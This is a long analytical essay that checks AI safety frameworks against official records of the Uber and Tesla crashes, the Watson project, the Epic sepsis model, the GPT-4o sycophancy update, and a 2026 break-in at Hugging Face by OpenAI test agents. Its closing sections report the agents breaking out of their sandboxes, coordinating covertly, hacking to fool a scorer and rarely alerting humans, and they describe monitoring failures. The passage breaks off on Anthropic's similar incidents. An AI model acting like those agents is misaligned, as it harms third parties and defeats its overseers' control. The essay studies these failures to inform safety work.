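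They start from an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, the heap eventually stops being a heap, but nobody can say at which grain. Philosophers have explained such vagueness in several ways, and Dobbe and colleagues connect three of these with approaches to AI:

- *Epistemicism* holds that there is an exact boundary, although people may not know where it is. The natural response is to gather more information, as value-alignment researchers do when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour.
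- *Ontic incomparabilism* holds that no fact about the world favours one boundary over another. Its adherents in AI stress that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and they tend to respond to a bad system by refusing it.
- *Semantic indeterminism* holds that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. Fairness researchers work in this spirit when they choose a definition of bias and adjust a system until its results count as equitable.

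Netflix's privacy policy allowed it to disclose ratings "on an anonymous basis". Applying that phrase requires deciding how easy it must be to identify a subscriber before data stop being anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov could inform that decision by measuring how many ratings an attacker needs, but their measurements could not determine how much risk a subscriber should bear so that Netflix can recommend better films.

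Dobbe and colleagues distinguish *normative uncertainty* from *normative indeterminacy*. In the first, a standard exists that the system has yet to learn, and a model can use probabilities to represent what it does not know. In the second, people have not agreed on a standard, so there is nothing for the system to learn. Observing people more closely to find out what they want can also do harm. For example, the ratings Netflix collected to learn its subscribers' tastes exposed those subscribers.

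The idea of "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are *on a par* when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. If privacy and good recommendations were exactly equal in value, a slightly better algorithm would make good recommendations the better choice, but it might not if the two are on a par. Chang wrote about one person's choice, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups, whose members also differ in interests and power.

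They ask developers to look for such choices at four stages, each with its own dilemma. The questions in the last column apply their scheme to the Netflix contest.

| Stage | Dilemma | Question for the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system's purpose | Including enough people, or reaching a decision | Do subscribers have a say in the rules? |
| Choosing what the model represents | Leaving out things that matter, or including things that should stay out | Should the data contain dates and postcodes? |
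| Optimising the model | Meeting the specification, or working safely in real use | Can an accurate algorithm win even if the data behind it expose people? |
| Putting it into use | *Exit*, the ability to leave, and *voice*, the ability to object and be heard | Can subscribers withdraw their ratings, or object before the release? |

Developers should settle in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from working, and leave the rest to the people affected. If dissent persists, they should keep open the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues call deliberation the goal of AI safety, not just the procedure for achieving it. That seems too strong, because a community can deliberate carefully and still approve a system that injures people. Dobbe and colleagues present their framework as conceptual and report no trial of it.

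Technical work can make a hard choice much easier. Another reader of Ohm's post suggested that contestants send their programs to Netflix, which would run them on its own computers and release only summary statistics. If that had worked, subscribers would have given up far less privacy for the same improvement. Developers should probably look for such designs before asking people to choose between two values.

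### How much "safety" can cover

The main objection to the broader view is that a notion of safety covering privacy, labour and climate no longer guides research. A researcher can test whether an impact penalty stops a robot from breaking vases, but she can't use a similar experiment to work out what annotators should earn. Economists and labour lawyers already study wages and have better tools for it. Every AI system also uses energy, so calling systems unsafe for using it doesn't help a developer choose between two designs unless somebody specifies how much is too much.

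Defenders of the broader view can reply that a narrow notion of safety still involves a choice of values and leaves that choice to developers. If harm counts as a safety failure only when it surprises the designer, the designer's concerns determine whose losses count. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for instance, an official who worried only about missed fraud could have called the system safe.

These arguments are largely compatible, because one concerns the range of harms and the other concerns whose expectations matter. Researchers could keep the range narrow and still drop the intent standard by counting any serious harm from a deployed system's behaviour, whether or not anybody expected it. That would include the teenagers' lost sleep, leave annotators' pay to labour researchers, and still give experimenters something to measure. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat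 harms of production as a problem for AI safety research, but a weak reason to exclude harms that a company foresees and accepts.

Some technical researchers evidently think a wider view can produce a research programme. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes areas of safety research that could benefit from treating AI as part of a larger social system. Its contributors include Victoria Krakovna, who had welcomed the 2016 list. The agenda is a collection of proposals, so it shows interest in the approach but no results yet.

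### Who takes part

Dropping the designer's intent as the standard leaves open who should decide what counts as serious harm. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which discusses events up to 2025, argues that current rules leave too much of this decision to the companies that develop and deploy AI. Companies lack independence and represent only people with an economic stake in them. Their internal routines can also filter out information about risk that regulators want them to find. Other scholars answer that only companies have the necessary expertise and resources. The essay accepts that companies' expertise is necessary but denies that it is enough.

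Governments have begun to require some participation. According to the essay, Biden administration guidance tells US federal agencies to involve affected people in designing AI systems, including in deciding how to reduce risk, and the Trump administration left that guidance intact. Agencies can choose their methods from an open-ended list. The EU's AI Act lets a wider range of people help write standards and a code of practice, but it mostly lets companies assess their own systems without involving outsiders.

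These rules give people a chance to be heard, but an agency could hold a consultation and change nothing. Dobbe and colleagues report concerns that organisations increasingly adopt participation in name only. The Netflix subscribers had more leverage because the law allowed courts to award at least $2,500 for each violation. But they could use it only after the first release, and the result was a cancellation rather than a better contest. In their open letter, Narayanan and Shmatikov called this a sad day for research. They had assumed that a second release might include only customers who opted in. Each subscriber could then have decided whether to take the risk, although a contest based on volunteers might have produced worse recommendations for everyone else.

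## What the official records say about the crashes and the Watson project

Raji and Dobbe use two car crashes and a cancer project to argue that failures often come from how people use and supervise a technology, not only from the technology itself. All three cases left official records, so readers can check Raji and Dobbe's accounts of them. The crashes are a good test of the argument because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both. The NTSB looks for the causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but does not assign blame. The main record of the cancer project is an audit of purchasing, which is much less informative about why a medical tool failed.

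### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division and was driving itself on a test route. An employee, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

Raji and Dobbe note that journalists focused on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. They consider this failure expected, because Uber was in effect testing an unfinished product on the public, and they place more importance on whether anyone would catch the error. Uber's managers could check recordings of their operators but rarely did, and Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB therefore declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

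The primary record of the pedestrian crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (Raji and Dobbe's reference list gives both crashes the same investigation number, which matches neither.) The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software used these sensors to classify each object and predict its path.

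| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
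| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; car holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

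The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

The software detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. This mattered because the software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. Suppose someone is 6 metres from a lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. A program can work out from two positions recorded a second apart that she will reach the lane in about four seconds. If it deletes the earlier position, it has no evidence that she is moving.

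After each change in classification, the software fell back on a typical goal for that kind of object. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to keep classifying someone as a pedestrian and measure her speed before it could predict that she would cross.

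Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw them. The gap in the software therefore came from a poor requirement, not from an unfamiliar environment.

### Delayed braking

When the software finally determined that a collision was imminent, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they allowed time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. However, the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

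Uber had designed the car to brake hard after the delay only if it could avoid the collision entirely without decelerating at more than 7 m/s². Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the collision point. At a constant deceleration $a$, a car moving at speed $v$ stops in a distance of

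$$x = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would need about 27 metres. Immediate braking at full force might therefore just have stopped the car in time. Immediate braking at Uber's limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration per second. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision unless Uber had also changed the other braking limits or the system had predicted her path earlier.

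### Missing safeguards

The Volvo had its own system for warning drivers and braking for pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With that system on, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

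Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, using a dummy with a bicycle, also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed significantly. The conflict between the two companies' systems was a solvable engineering problem, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority.

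With Volvo's system off, the operator was the main remaining safeguard. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction at that time.

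The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit her path, and nothing blocked the view.

Uber checked on its operators too rarely to make them a dependable safeguard. In Tempe, the company had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but managers usually reviewed the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator involved.

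Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it put more test cars on the road. Recording unusual events had been the second person's job. A tablet had made this easier, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 people but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations handled safety as an additional duty and had no experience in safety management.

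### The cause and the contributing factors

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's failings separately, as contributing factors:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
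- inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching an automated system that rarely fails.

The NTSB attributed all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited, as contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Raji and Dobbe are therefore wrong about the official cause. Their emphasis is easier to defend, because the NTSB's abstract describes Uber's safety culture as a focus of the investigation. Of the 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's design, oversight or safety management, while two concern the operator's attention. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state officials. Dobbe's later warning against reducing an accident to one "root cause" applies well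 here, because the probable cause alone gives a poor picture of the investigation.

The record gives less support to Raji and Dobbe's broader conclusion that the primary causes of both crashes were people's failure to engage with the safety features, "rather than the technical function of the safety feature itself". In Tempe, those features included emergency braking, and the NTSB found that restricting Uber's braking and disabling Volvo's had both increased the risk of testing.

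Uber later simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the car would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her without the operator's help. If the company's own simulation is right, better software could have prevented the death, and so could an attentive operator. It makes little sense to ask which was the real cause, especially since Uber was responsible for both the software and the supervision.

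The investigation also supports a wider view than the one in the 2020 paper. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with someone inside. Safety reports to the federal regulator were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had testing permits in California alone. The road's design may also have encouraged people to cross. Its central strip had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

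In an added statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". This makes the 2016 definition hard to apply, because it requires an unexpected result. Uber expected its software to make errors but presumably did not expect this death, so whether the death was unexpected depends on whether the definition refers to the type of failure or the particular event.

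Only the operator was convicted in the criminal case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The Tesla crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance systems that control the car's speed and keep it in its lane. Unlike Uber's operator, he was not a test driver, and his car was a model that Tesla sold to the public.

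Raji and Dobbe argue that the driver could have interrupted Autopilot but that the "bewildered and terrified driver was not prepared to take any action at all". They attribute this to over-reliance on automation and a poor understanding of its limits.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the truck was turning left across the Tesla's lanes. The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. It passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof, and continued for hundreds of feet. Neither the car's collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

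The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, together with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the driver stop attending to the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB's probable cause in both crashes was ultimately a lack of adequate safety measures. They leave out the truck driver, whose ordinary traffic violation comes first in the NTSB's finding for Williston. That crash was therefore not solely a failure of AI or its supervision. The violation does not excuse Autopilot's design, though, since drivers and automated systems have to cope with other people's mistakes.

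The description of a bewildered and terrified driver conflicts with the NTSB's finding that he was inattentive and did not react to the truck. He was alone in the car, so nobody could describe his state of mind. The NTSB also found that sight distance did not affect the crash, which suggests that he could have seen the truck if he had been looking.

The difference matters for prevention. Training or a simpler way to take control might help a driver who sees a danger and freezes, but a driver who is not looking needs something to regain his attention, or a car that can avoid the danger without him. The record supports Raji and Dobbe's general point that a means of interrupting a system is no use if nobody is watching, but not their account of what happened.

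Raji and Dobbe also quote the NTSB as finding that the Tesla could not "recognize the impending crash". EHS Today reports a longer version of the finding, that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing truck. The missing words would have strengthened their case. The system had not malfunctioned, and the driver was relying on it beyond the limits of its design.

Still, the technical safeguards were inadequate. Goldin reports in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* that the NTSB warned misuse would remain a risk unless automated systems restricted themselves to suitable conditions. If Autopilot had worked only on roads without crossing traffic, the driver could not have used it at that junction. Raji and Dobbe themselves quote the NTSB's finding that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel did not effectively keep drivers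 engaged. This finding concerns the technical function of a safety feature, so it contradicts their conclusion.

There were other crashes like this one. In March 2019, a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, died when his Tesla struck a semitrailer with Autopilot engaged, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The NTSB had also identified over-reliance as part of the cause of a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California. A few cases are not enough to calculate a crash rate, but the repetition suggests that telling drivers to pay attention was not enough.

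Uber could also have learned from the Williston crash, because the NTSB adopted its findings on that crash on 12 September 2017, just as Uber was moving to a single operator. Uber's operator then supervised the 11.2-mile Tempe route 73 times, or about 820 miles, before the fatal trip. Research cited in the Tempe investigation shows that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, so a more reliable driving system can need stronger checks on the person supervising it.

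### Whether road testing is "safe exploration"

Raji and Dobbe treat both crashes as failures of safe exploration, but the NTSB does not describe the car in Tempe as exploring. Uber's cars there all used the same system and followed routes the company had mapped in advance. The cars recorded what happened, operators marked unusual events, and engineers used the information to develop the software.

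The term "exploration" fits Uber better if the company, not the car, is exploring. Uber chose where to test, how fast to drive and how many people to put in each car, and it learned from the results. In that case, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" usefully suggests letting a drone experiment only where a trusted controller could rescue it from a mistake. Uber instead removed one of the two human safeguards in each car while testing at up to 45 mph.

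When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. A car at 25 mph needs only about 31% of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, because braking distance increases with the square of speed ($25^2/45^2 \approx 0.31$).

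This is a reasonable extension of safe exploration, but it changes who has to solve the problem. Uber's managers could have decided to hire a second operator without any new research, and an algorithm that explores cautiously would not have made them do so.

Road testing may also be justified if developers limit the danger. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB reported that 36,560 people died on the country's highways in 2018 and argued that automation could substantially reduce such deaths. Developers may need some road testing to achieve that. But the possible benefit to future road users does not settle how much risk a company may impose on people who happen to be nearby, nor does it justify skipping inexpensive precautions.

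The Tesla crash is a much weaker example. Tesla collected data from customers' cars to train new models, as Raji and Dobbe describe, but the official account of the crash does not depend on this. The driver could have relied on Autopilot in the same way even if his car had recorded no data. In Tempe, by contrast, the car was on the road to test and improve the software.

### Watson at M. D. Anderson

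The third case is the Oncology Expert Advisor, an attempt by IBM and the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston to use IBM's Watson system to advise doctors on treatment. Raji and Dobbe present it as an example of scalable oversight. They write that privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. In their account, its advice was often too general and it could not adapt to new treatments, so the project shut down without doctors trusting the system with real patients.

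They cite an internal investigation for the claim that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard", but the document in their reference list is a 2016 University of Texas System review of procurement procedures. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the review mainly found that the centre had broken procurement rules while spending $62.1 million. According to a news report carried by MacSurfer, the centre also failed to follow basic procedures for overseeing contracts and invoices. A vendor's blog post, Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*, quotes the audit as finding that the project "was not approved through established IT governance".

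These findings concern how the centre bought and managed the system. They do not establish whether its recommendations were good, because a hospital can buy an accurate tool improperly. Raji and Dobbe's claim about the "gold standard" needed support from a clinical evaluation, and a procurement review is only weak evidence for it.

A more serious problem is that Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's end to a new drug that they date to 2018, after the project had ended. The drug treats tumours with a particular genetic mutation, and US regulators approved it with results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Raji and Dobbe argue that results from those four patients would not have changed Watson's advice, and that the programme shut down "as a result". But IBM had withdrawn its support in September 2016, The Cancer Letter called the project abandoned in February 2017, and even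 the article that Raji and Dobbe cite for the shutdown dates from 2017.

One possible explanation is that they confused two projects. IBM was also working with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and that work led to a commercial product, according to MacSurfer. A 2018 drug could have exposed a weakness in a product that was still in use. The same confusion may affect the claim about patient records, so it is safer not to treat it as established fact about the Houston system.

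The drug example still illustrates what can go wrong. If all four lung cancer patients had responded to the drug, their results alone would rule out only a true response rate below about 47%, at the 95% confidence level. Doctors had reason to consider all 55 patients together because the drug targeted a mutation that can occur in different organs. A system that learned mainly from past lung cancer cases might give the four new ones almost no weight. This problem is closer to distributional shift than to scalable oversight, because medical practice changed after the system learned from older evidence.

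The available records give more detail about how the project ended than about why. IBM withdrew, and M. D. Anderson barred the use of Watson on its patients and sought bids from other contractors. Raji and Dobbe use the case to suggest that some tasks do not suit machine learning. The centre's search for a replacement suggests that it had not reached that conclusion, though it may have been too optimistic.

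Raji and Dobbe also call IBM's genomics product the most successful Watson launch up to that time, on the grounds that genetic data are structured and suit pattern recognition. They cite a 2019 magazine article but do not give a measure of success, such as better diagnoses, sales or the number of hospitals using it. The product from the Sloan Kettering project was entering hospitals around the world in 2017, so it might have rivaled the genomics product in the number of hospitals using it. The claim is therefore too vague to show that genomics was a better use of machine learning. In 2022, IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

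The records best support describing the Houston project as a failed purchase. Poor or incomplete training data may have contributed, but a procurement audit cannot show that. Scalable oversight is a problem for this kind of tool. If a specialist needs half an hour to check one recommendation, checking 10,000 takes 5,000 hours, and even then nobody knows which patients will survive longest. Developers may therefore use agreement with guidelines as a quicker measure. However, the records do not show that a shortage of specialist checks caused this project to fail.

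The three cases support Raji and Dobbe to different degrees:

| Case | Technical causes | Organisational causes | Support for the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions; Uber limited emergency braking and disabled Volvo's | Few checks on operators, one person per car, no safety plan, weak state oversight | Strong on poor supervision, but the official cause was the operator's inattention and the technical causes mattered more than the paper suggests |
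| Tesla, Williston | Autopilot could not identify the crossing truck, did not restrict itself to suitable roads and monitored attention poorly | Tesla relied on warnings to prevent misuse | Partial: the NTSB confirms over-reliance, but the paper omits the truck driver and has no good evidence for his counterpart's terror |
| Watson, M. D. Anderson | Not established by the audit; unsuitable data are possible | The centre broke procurement rules and managed contracts poorly | Weak: the audit shows an organisational failure, but not the clinical one that the paper describes, and the drug came too late to end the project |

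## Whether later failures fit the 2016 problems

The crashes and the Watson project happened before AI agents could write software or work on a task for a whole day without help. Agents can now do both, and in 2026 some broke into other companies' computers. Researchers can learn most of what they need from careful case studies if newer systems fail in much the same ways as older ones, but if more capable systems fail in new ways, researchers also have to reason about failures before there is evidence of them, as Amodei and colleagues tried to do in 2016.

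### What each side would expect

Amodei and colleagues thought side effects were much more likely in complex environments, and that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. If they were right, the same mechanisms should appear in later failures and do more harm as systems gain autonomy.

Although Raji and Dobbe made no forecast, their argument implies that investigators who look closely at failures should keep finding, whatever the technology, that managers neglected a safeguard, that staff did not act on a warning, or that nobody had checked whether the task made sense.

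The 2016 view and its critics can both be correct about later failures. An agent that cheats on a badly run test, for example, fits both views. The 2016 view would be weakened if capable agents did harm mainly through mechanisms missing from the paper's list, or if the listed problems faded without any research on them. If organisations that isolated their systems well and acted on every warning had the same failures as careless ones, that would weaken the critics' view.

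### Distributional shift and the Epic sepsis model

The 2020 paper left out distributional shift and reward hacking, but its method works for both. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, is a good test case for distributional shift. The health records company Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

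*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

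At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

The Epic sepsis model's failure looks like distributional shift, because the model did worse in a hospital that had not supplied its training data. But some of the gap probably arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A model can accurately predict which patients will be billed for sepsis and still miss patients who have it. That fault is closer to a wrong objective, and it would remain even if every hospital had the same patients.

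The Covid-19 pandemic is a cleaner example because the hospitals and the model stayed the same while the patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% after the first Covid cases arrived, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient more than doubled ($1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2$). Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because Covid patients were often very ill. The Michigan hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020.

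Distributional shift, one of the 2016 problems, explains why the accuracy of Epic's model could fall, but not why hundreds of hospitals used it for years with so little independent testing. Epic kept the model's details private, and hospitals could switch it on without first checking it against their own records. Hospitals would still have to run that check even if better methods for detecting unfamiliar data made it easier.

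Epic rebuilt the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. This is a technical remedy for distributional shift, but each hospital needs staff who can carry it out. Later studies of the original version suggest that the remedy was needed. One found that the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network. Another, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), tested the model again at Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.62 when counting only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance, so it may have been detecting the doctors' suspicions. These results do not show how well the rebuilt model works.

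### Reward hacking and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, and the models learn to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

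Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1 - w$, the candid answer scores $8 - 3w$ overall and the flattering one scores $6 + 3w$. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third, even though nobody has asked for flattery and quality outweighs approval until $w$ reaches one half.

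Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of trial users seemed to prefer the new version. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results with users and later called this the wrong decision.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains much of this failure. A measure that normally indicates a good answer stopped doing so once the model optimised it. The paper also helps explain why the trial gave false reassurance, since both the trial and the new reward signal measured users' approval. Only the expert testers supplied independent evidence, and the paper has no term for a company's decision to overrule them.

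OpenAI's remedies addressed both parts. It said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. The account comes entirely from OpenAI, so nobody outside the company has checked how much the added reward signal contributed or how strongly the testers objected.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

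In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts in released products, to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the internet or other agents.

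*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

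In a technical report published the same day in August, OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking and writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were pursuing a passing score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

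The agents also did not need the attack to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented that check. Agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their task, and Platformer reports that the investigators' search found only three to six that briefly considered alerting a human.

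Unsolvable tasks had a large part in this. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when allowed to reason for longer, which fits the 2016 expectation that autonomy makes such problems worse.

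OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software copied the hidden original and was rewarded. Cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

Other 2016 problems fit too. OpenAI writes that messages from other agents took the models outside their usual training situations, which is distributional shift. The damage to Hugging Face was a negative side effect, because the agents' scoring did not count it. But almost any harm to a third party fits that definition, so the match is weak evidence for the 2016 list. Reward hacking is a more specific diagnosis, and both investigations support it.

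### The warnings OpenAI had

The technical report also provides a good deal of evidence for the critics.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
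| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

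The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised its own involvement a week after the attack ended and eight weeks after the May observation. According to OpenAI, the incident managers did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. In Dobbe's terms, this was a failure of observability, because one team's information did not reach the people who could act on it.

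Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as showing that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue, so the pause rule may matter more than the extra monitoring.

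### Anthropic's incidents and its change of verdict

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

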